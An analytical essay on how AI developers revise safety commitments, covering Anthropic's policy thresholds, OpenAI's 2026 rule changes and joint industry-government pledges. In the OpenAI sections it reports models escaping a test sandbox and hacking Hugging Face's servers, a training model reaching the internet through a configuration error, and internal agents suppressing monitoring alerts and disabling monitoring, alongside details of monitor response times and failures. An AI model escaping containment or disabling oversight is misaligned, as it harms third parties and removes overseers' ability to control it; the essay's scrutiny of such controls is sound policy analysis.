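On 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that help develop new chemical or biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, develop weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes like COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could design and use a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. But the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse.

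The revision therefore raised the amount of help a model must provide and lowered the harm the weapon must be able to cause. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work on an exceptionally deadly virus, but cannot replace the specialist the team lacks, crosses only the old threshold. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, crosses only the new one.

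Anthropic also clarified some terms. For example, it now compares what a team could do with the model against what the same team could do with the best AI models of 2023. This stops the threshold from rising as other AI tools improve.

Anthropic said in the policy's changelog that it had revised the threshold. It called the change a clarification in the report it published with its next model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected to that label and called the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross. He also doubted that a shortage of leading specialists is the only obstacle that matters. He is right about the label, but "strictly" is too strong because Anthropic also lowered the level of harm in the threshold. The revision probably still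 loosened the threshold in practice, since a model will usually be able to help an expert team before it can replace the team's best scientist.

Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic published its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the old wording, apart from the requirement of damage far beyond COVID-19, so the revision may be why Mythos 5 was judged not to have crossed the threshold.

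Anthropic had less reason to avoid crossing this threshold than it would have had under its earlier promise to pause. Under version 3.3, it committed only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on them. These steps would have taken some work but would not have stopped a release.

### Whether the timing is suspicious

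When Anthropic revises a rule just before a release, people may suspect that it did so to allow the release. Assessing this requires looking at all the revisions, including those that nobody found suspicious.

| Version | Date | Next major model | Days between | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | Mixed, mostly looser |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 52 | Mixed |
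| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 42 | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 5 | Mostly clarifying |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 or more | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 or fewer | Mixed, probably looser |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 16 | Mixed |

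Four of the eight revisions came within two weeks of the next major model, but Anthropic announces models so often that we would expect some to do so by chance. Of the 113 days from 2 April to 23 July 2026, at least 42 (37%) fell in the two weeks before the announcement of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or Opus 5. Including Opus 4.8, which also came out in this period, raises the share to as much as half. Two of Anthropic's four revisions in this period fell that close to a new model, and we would expect one or two if it had chosen the dates at random.

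The size of a revision also has little to do with how close it was to a release. Anthropic made its most important withdrawal in version 3.0, six weeks before Mythos Preview, while version 3.1 came only five days before that model and changed much less. The one revision that clearly made the policy stricter had no major release soon after it. We would expect this if Anthropic loosened rules for the sake of releases, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case.

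A better test is whether the new model would have faced a heavier requirement under the old text. Opus 4 would have, because it was subject to the third level of security, which had just become easier to meet. Mythos 5 might have, but Opus 5 probably would not have. Anthropic had changed the threshold for automating AI research sixteen days earlier, so that a doubling of progress counts only if it "seems likely" to lead to even faster progress, not merely if it "could". But Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, which had not crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

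Even when the old text would have mattered, the test doesn't reveal the motive. Staff apply the policy closely when they prepare a release, so they will find real defects just when they have the strongest reason to want a looser rule. If Anthropic were only repairing defects, some of its late changes should make a release harder. The lower level of harm in version 3.3 does this, but the narrower protection against insiders in version 2.2 does not. The change in version 2.2 is therefore more suspicious, although Anthropic might have made it even if no release had been approaching.

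### Dates and thresholds fail differently

When the deadline of 1 October 2026 arrived, any reader of the roadmap could tell that the goal on Claude's constitution was due and that Anthropic had not yet reported on it. The company could finish the work, move the date, retire the goal or say nothing, and readers would be able to see which it had done. With a fixed date, people know when to assess the work, though they may still disagree about whether it was good enough, as with a security project that Anthropic "broadly achieved".

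When a commitment depends on a capability threshold, people can disagree about whether it applies yet. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards can conclude that its model falls short of the threshold, or define the threshold so that it does, without postponing anything. Anthropic reached a similar judgement on the weapons threshold for Mythos 5.1 in September, again with what it called "some uncertainty". That judgement may well be correct, but outsiders can't point to a day on which the company missed a deadline.

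A policy can reduce this problem by requiring the company to treat a model as over the threshold when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's did before version 3.0. Without that rule, Anthropic could say its judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than before and still treat the model as below the threshold. If the old rule had applied to the new threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce stronger evidence or add the safeguards.

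Thresholds have an important advantage over dates because they are tied to the danger itself. A company can meet every deadline and still act too late if its models improve faster than it expected. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then, but its broadest security goal is not due until 1 July 2027. If such systems arrive in February, Anthropic could lack protections it wanted to have, even though the deadline would still be months away. A date can also come too early, forcing a company to spend effort on a danger that has not yet appeared.

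The evaluation interval combined dates and thresholds by setting dates for checking whether a model had reached a threshold. This prevents a company from avoiding a threshold by not testing for it, but it doesn't settle who interprets the results. A deadline can also depend on an event that has no deadline itself. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

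A company can also relax a schedule without moving the deadline. Anthropic's Risk Reports are still due every three to six months. Under version 3.1, each report had to cover every model that was public when the report was published. Since version 3.4, a report may describe the situation up to 30 days earlier, so it can be on time and still leave out the newest models. Anthropic says this will help it write more thorough reports. The gap is small, because Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the newest models are often the ones readers most want to know about.

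## When revision makes a commitment stricter

A company under pressure sometimes makes its promises stricter. OpenAI repeatedly tightened its rules for training and testing models between July and November 2026, after its own models broke into another company's systems. It did this even though the changes slowed its research and used a lot of computing power.

### A breach and a threshold

In July, OpenAI was testing models in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI already monitored some models for dangerous behaviour, but not the one that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is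 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each kind of job before letting it resume.

Soon afterwards, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the breach, so this was a second reason for caution. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

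OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required the slowdown, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out. When a test result was unclear, OpenAI also chose the interpretation that went against its commercial interest. Anthropic had stopped requiring this of itself six months earlier. But OpenAI did not stop developing Astra altogether, and it had launched the model by 11 September.

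OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. The company had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company told reporters the same day that it was rewriting the framework, and that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

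### The second pause

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

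OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October under a stricter rule that its frontier models train offline, using stored web pages instead of the live internet. After the July breach, it had left some internet connections open for services such as logging and authentication. It then used AI agents to look for weaknesses in these services, and they found some in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that OpenAI would keep the offline rule until better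 safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). On 18 November, two days after agreeing to let four outside organisations assess its safeguards, OpenAI published an overview of its protections from training to release. The company acknowledged that safety cases slow its releases but said they make it more confident about going ahead, IT之家 reported.

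### Costs and response times

All the figures for how much computing power these safeguards use and how fast they work come from OpenAI. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output. The Next Web overstated this as "a fifth of the machine", because the estimate covers only the output that OpenAI monitors. The percentage also varies a lot between jobs.

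Even so, the burden is considerable. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some of the capacity it used for monitoring might otherwise have served paying customers. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give an amount.

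The September incident was an early test of the response times:

| Step | OpenAI's stated rule or figure | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff | Aim of 30 minutes after the system notices worrying activity | Alert within 15 minutes |
| Deciding whether to stop | Pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | Review began after 3 minutes, but staff were unsure whether to stop the run |
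| Stopping the model | Within 35 seconds of an instruction, using Control Room (announced in November) | The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later |

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the details of the failure. The 30-minute limit for pausing applies to likely violations of a critical security boundary. An escape onto the internet seems to be one, and if so, OpenAI exceeded the limit by about two hours, a month after announcing it. Business Today mentioned only the two fast steps and presented staff's ability to investigate while the run continued as an advantage.

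Control Room would not have fixed the whole problem, because its 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop a job. OpenAI also replayed its records of the July breach through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident, knowing what had gone wrong.

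### Practice ahead of the text

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework it announced more than three months earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says the company is working on a framework to codify its practices. Six weeks later, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every agentic research job, but its main written commitment was still the April 2025 version.

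OpenAI's practice had therefore become stricter than its Preparedness Framework, which makes it hard to hold the company to the stricter standard. In May, OpenAI had named the framework as the document that would define its practices where they went beyond the law, but it announced the rule on offline training in a blog post. Because the rule exists only there, OpenAI might be able to restore internet access next spring without revising the framework or following its procedure for approving changes. It would also be hard to call this a quiet breach, because OpenAI promised only to wait until it judged its safeguards good enough.

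The 20% is an estimate of a cost, and OpenAI would break no promise by finding a cheaper way to monitor its models. The Next Web wrote in August that this was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to, but the 30-minute limits are closer to commitments, even though the company only "aims" to meet the first and its teams are "expected" to follow the second. Outsiders normally learn whether OpenAI met these limits only if the company tells them.

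Blog posts may still have legal consequences. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, arguing that its promises about safety and security were deceptive (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If a court agrees, a company could be liable for what it says about its safeguards, wherever it says it. That would make informal promises more reliable, but it might also lead companies to make fewer of them.

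### Why OpenAI tightened its rules

OpenAI's changes look like a response to new information. It found out that a test environment it had trusted could fail, that it had underestimated a model, and later that nearly all its remaining connections to the internet had weaknesses. If it had known this in 2025, it would probably have written stricter rules then. It also tightened its rules in stages, closing some connections after the first escape and the rest after the second.

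Bonta disputes this account of what OpenAI knew. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. He also noted that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If he is right, the breach mainly changed the consequences of ignoring a danger OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

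The lawsuit cannot explain the pauses, the offline rule or Control Room, which all came before it, though fear of a lawsuit may have contributed. Bonta wants a court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents he counts were one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the other remedies probably worry OpenAI more, although a court could count many more violations. The company was under public pressure well before November. By September, former researchers' warnings were spreading widely and employees were resigning. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that by late October, OpenAI had informed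 more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to want better security. In October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company can't safely rely on such agents for its own research, whatever its competitors do. The offline rule may also have been less of a sacrifice than it sounds, since OpenAI says training and most evaluation don't need live internet access.

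Self-interest also helps explain which rules OpenAI tightened. Most of them are about containing and monitoring models inside the company, where an escape directly threatens OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September safety-case guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude the use of finished models. OpenAI has not restored persuasion to the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, and the harms of persuasion would fall mostly on other people.

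OpenAI may also have hoped its rivals would follow. Altman told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, Siddiqui reported. That month OpenAI also promised to work with them on common standards "with or without government support". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for such standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

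But OpenAI did not make its pauses conditional on anyone else's. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI also does not seem to have used the clause it added in April 2025 for responding to careless rivals. Pausing first may have made its later call for common standards more credible, but there is little sign yet that other labs followed. Anthropic did delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said its decision had nothing to do with security incidents.

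Sceptics can reply that adopting a stricter rule after a failure also repairs a company's reputation. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and the September pause lasted 11 days. Much of the new monitoring closed a gap that OpenAI itself had left. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Next Web reported the disbanding as fact and wrote that OpenAI had described it as streamlining before a possible public share offering.

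These are good reasons to doubt OpenAI's account, but concern for its reputation doesn't explain its decisions well on its own. A company that cared only about its image could have announced new monitoring without shelving a model it was about to release, and it would have had little reason to reveal that its staff took hours to end a run. New information and self-interest probably explain most of what the new rules contain, while public pressure may better explain why OpenAI acted so quickly and announced so much of what it did.

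### Incidents and deadlines

In the earlier example of two AI companies, each gains 2 by dropping a safeguard that its rival keeps. Suppose that a company without the safeguard also risks an accident in which it would lose 10. If the company thinks the chance of an accident is 10%, its expected loss is 1, so it drops the safeguard. If a near miss raises its estimate to 30%, the expected loss rises to 3 and it keeps the safeguard.

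Public anger can have the same effect without changing anyone's view of the danger. If the chance of an accident stays at 10% but customers and courts would now punish one three times as severely, the expected loss is again 3. So OpenAI's behaviour alone cannot show how much of the tightening came from learning and how much from pressure.

After an incident, a company expects to lose more by going without a safeguard. As a deadline approaches, keeping the requirement becomes harder to justify commercially, because the missing safeguard is then most likely to be delaying a product. If the safeguard starts to take three months instead of one, so that dropping it gains the company 6, an expected loss of 3 is no longer enough to make the company keep it. A company can therefore tighten its rules after an incident and loosen them before its next big release without changing its mind about the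 danger.

OpenAI faced both pressures at once in August. Seventeen days after disclosing the breach, it announced that Astra might be Critical. The breach was still in the news, so wrongly judging Astra to be below the threshold would have been especially embarrassing. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have been as cautious without that publicity.

The effect of an incident may also wear off. In the example, the company drops the safeguard again once it thinks the chance of an accident is below 20%, and a few uneventful months might persuade it of that. OpenAI's new rules are vulnerable to this because it pays for monitoring every day, while the goodwill it earned by announcing them will fade. If it writes the rules into the Preparedness Framework while the breach is recent, it will have to either revise that text openly to abandon them later or risk being caught breaking its word.

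## Promises made jointly by companies and governments

OpenAI made its 2026 pauses alone, without knowing whether its rivals would do anything similar. A joint promise is supposed to remove that uncertainty by placing the same burden on every company that signs. But the signatories first have to agree on a text, and afterwards each has a reason to watch whether the others keep to it.

### What changes when many sign

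Suppose six companies are negotiating how long to test each model before release. The most cautious would accept 90 days, but the least cautious would accept no more than 10. If all six have to sign, they can't agree on more than 10. They could leave the least cautious company out, but the other five would then have to compete with it. Negotiators therefore often look for wording that every company can accept without changing its position. They may promise "robust" testing, which each company can interpret as it likes, or let each company choose its own number of days. All six can then sign, but the disagreement returns when they have to carry out the promise.

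One company's exit can also change what the others decide. Suppose the first of the six companies will stop testing if any rival stops, the second if two do, and so on up to the sixth, which would continue even if all five others stopped. While all six are testing, none wants to leave. But if the sixth runs out of money and stops, the first stops too. Two companies have now stopped, so the second does as well, and this continues until none are testing.

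If the most nervous company had been willing to stay after one departure, no other company would have followed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar one doesn't. Even someone who has read a joint promise and knows most of its signatories well will therefore find it hard to predict whether the promise will survive the first defection.

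### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

In a joint pause commitment, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This went further than anything in the White House accord of 2026, but each company would set its own thresholds and so decide when the promise applied. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in the process.

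The deadline did lead some companies to publish frameworks. Meta published its first on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit. Soon afterwards, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one.

xAI published only a draft that February. It covered unspecified future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed this date, 10 May. The finished framework came out on 20 August, more than three months late by xAI's own schedule and six months after the summit. This was a quiet breach that anyone with a calendar could detect. It doesn't seem to have led other companies to withdraw their frameworks, perhaps because xAI gained little over its rivals by being late with a document.

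It is less clear whether Google broke its commitments in 2025. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March but did not publish a model card, a short document on a model's tests and limitations, until 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google had described the first release as experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians had a good case that a model available to the public should come with its safety results. But the companies had agreed on a deadline only for their frameworks. They had promised to be open about how they applied them without saying how soon after a release, so the 22-day gap did not clearly break the commitments.

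In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold models back, which is hard to reconcile with the joint pause commitment. Anthropic might reply that the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds and that it had changed its own thresholds. The signatories created no body to interpret the text, so nobody has the job of deciding whether that reply is good enough.

### When the government asks for the change

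A joint promise can also change because a government's priorities change. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by May 2026 both companies had renegotiated their agreements. CAISI said the renegotiation was meant to align the agreements with the priorities in Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI made their own agreements at the same time.

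CAISI's explanation doesn't specify which terms changed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now have more or fewer obligations to the government. The basic arrangement seems to remain in place. CAISI still tests models mainly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and it had completed more than 40 assessments by May, including some of unreleased models. Three more companies had also joined, which probably made the system as a whole stronger.

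Changing a promise is ordinarily not wrong if the person it was made to agrees. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their word. But the agreements were also meant to reassure the public, which had no say in the new terms.

It is also unclear how freely a company can refuse when a government asks for changes. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A company in a dispute with one department has good reason to accommodate another, although Tom's Hardware does not link the Pentagon dispute to the talks with CAISI.

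The government's part in these agreements is also fragile. As of May, CAISI had no permanent legal basis, and lawmakers had not passed proposals to give it one. Its new director, Collin Burns, had also just left after four days in the job. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

The day before CAISI announced the agreements, news reports said the administration was considering compulsory review of models before release. In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump made the review voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The White House still presented it as part of a programme of deregulation, and its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced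 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also celebrates the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The prospect of compulsory review may have made voluntary testing more attractive to companies, though they had probably been negotiating for some time before the reports appeared.

Voluntary pledges can weaken when the government that sponsored them leaves office. The Biden-era pledges of 2023 contained no explicit rules, so a company that lost interest could do less without formally withdrawing. After the 2024 election, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted to FedScoop that companies would feel less federal pressure to act in the public interest. MIT Technology Review had by then found improvements in security testing and watermarking, but said companies needed to report more publicly on what their systems could do. FedScoop noted that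 it was unclear whether the pledges had caused the progress.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures. It commits the companies to what they call four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

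The first layer is internal controls. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent its models from hacking into systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes an assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on any problems.

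The order of the layers is sensible, because each one checks those before it. But the companies did not define "robust", their word for the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Two companies' controls could therefore both work by their own auditors' standards but protect the public to very different degrees. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, which might narrow these differences.

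The accord contains no dates or penalties, although one of Trump's orders that day did set a deadline, giving officials 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and the companies wrote that they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law required them. They also wrote that "over time" it might make sense to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring stress that this does not amount to supporting legislation now.

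AP reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was among those sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and said the consequences would grow as models improved. Those incidents seem to have influenced the text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the promise about hacking with disclosures by three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, that their models had reached beyond test environments. All three had already promised or begun work on better controls, so this part of the accord was probably easy for them to accept.

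Other technology executives, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The six signatories therefore have at least one large competitor without the same obligations. Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May, so its failure to sign doesn't show that it opposes outside scrutiny. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

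### What the December dates added

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set the first dates. The White House used three different expressions for how firmly the companies had accepted them. The table compares the September text with the December statement, as CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quote it. (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet.)

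| Step | September accord | December statement | Date | How firm in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust" controls on capabilities and alignment | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on alignment | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Standards for the controls | No separate step, but regular meetings on industry standards | Have "minimum internal standards" in place | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" |
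| Internal team | Empower a team to check the controls | Form a team | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Outside auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire an external auditor to "monitor model safety" | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Board committee | Designate an independent committee to oversee the work and ensure that problems are fixed | Have the committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

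In September, the companies wrote that they were "committed" to the controls and audits in general. In December, the White House used "committed" only for the minimum standards, which are the vaguest item on the list. A company could meet the deadline for those standards with a short document describing what it already does. A board committee meeting is easy to verify, but the companies will only "aim to" hold one.

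The weaker verb may have an innocent explanation. Executives can't order an independent committee to meet, so they may have been unwilling to guarantee that it would. The White House wrote the statement, and its staff may not have chosen each verb carefully. "Agreed", used for the internal team and the auditor, is CNA's word and not part of its quotation, so only the contrast between "aim" and "committed" deserves much weight.

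The most important difference is that the companies promised technical controls in September, but the December statement requires them only to announce a timetable for putting those controls in place by 31 December. A public timetable could still be useful, since outsiders could check progress against it in 2027. But a company whose timetable runs to 2029 will have met the December milestone in full.

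Some smaller changes in wording may matter later. The September accord allowed an "auditor or evaluator", while the December milestone mentions only an auditor. OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations assess its safeguards, and it could argue that one of them counts as an auditor. The auditor was originally meant to assess whether the controls work, but is now meant to monitor the safety of models. This could be a broader job or a looser description of the same one. In September the companies promised to prevent "unintended" access to other systems, but the White House now refers to "unexpected" access. An intrusion that a company had been warned about could be unintended without being unexpected, though there is little reason to read much into this change unless a company later relies on it.

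The December statement did not replace the accord, so everything the companies promised in September still stands. The new dates make the accord somewhat stricter, because companies can no longer do nothing indefinitely. But people may come to treat the milestones as the whole commitment. Companies that have formed a team, hired an auditor and published a timetable would then appear to have complied, even if their controls don't work.

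The timetable is also the only item in the published parts of the statement that companies have to announce. A company that hires an auditor has good reason to publicise it, but a company that hasn't hired one by 31 December could stay silent, and outsiders might not know for weeks.

Neither CNA nor Sputnik mentions any signatory asking for different terms on 3 December. Such a request could explain the verb "aim" or the absence of stricter milestones, but the statement doesn't include what the companies or officials proposed at the start of the meeting. Any later request would probably go to the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Crowell & Moring. The group's report on the risks and opportunities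 of AI is due 120 days after the announcement, on about 1 February 2027. That is the day after the last of the accord's milestones, so the group could report on whether the companies met them, although Trump did not ask it to.

### Offers to slow down together

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Several company leaders have offered to slow down, but mostly as part of an arrangement with others.

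In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies have since given evaluators less access than these commitments implied.

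Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He wanted companies to start coordinating voluntarily because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he accepted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

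Competition law makes joint promises difficult because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warn that even the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. A company that delays a model on its own doesn't face this risk. The law therefore discourages joint promises to delay, which would best protect a cautious company from its rivals.

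According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed giving the leading companies any exemption, arguing that a few powerful companies in one country would end up writing the rules for everyone. The objection is serious because a limit on progress would also protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. It applies less to an agreement that a government supervises and that smaller companies can help write.

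#### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second part of his essay that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to better protect its models' weights and improve the models' alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research projects have continued.

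Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work in the meantime. This gives people time to study a new model before the company uses it to build the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

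None of these measures depends on what competitors do. But Amodei presented them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. As in its February policy, the company is willing to be cautious alone but does not want to promise this in advance.

The waiting period gives an unusually clear idea of how much competition matters to Anthropic. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter figure. Part of the difference may be that 14 days is a reasonable length for a first trial. The rest is probably because Anthropic thinks it can't wait longer unless its rivals do too.

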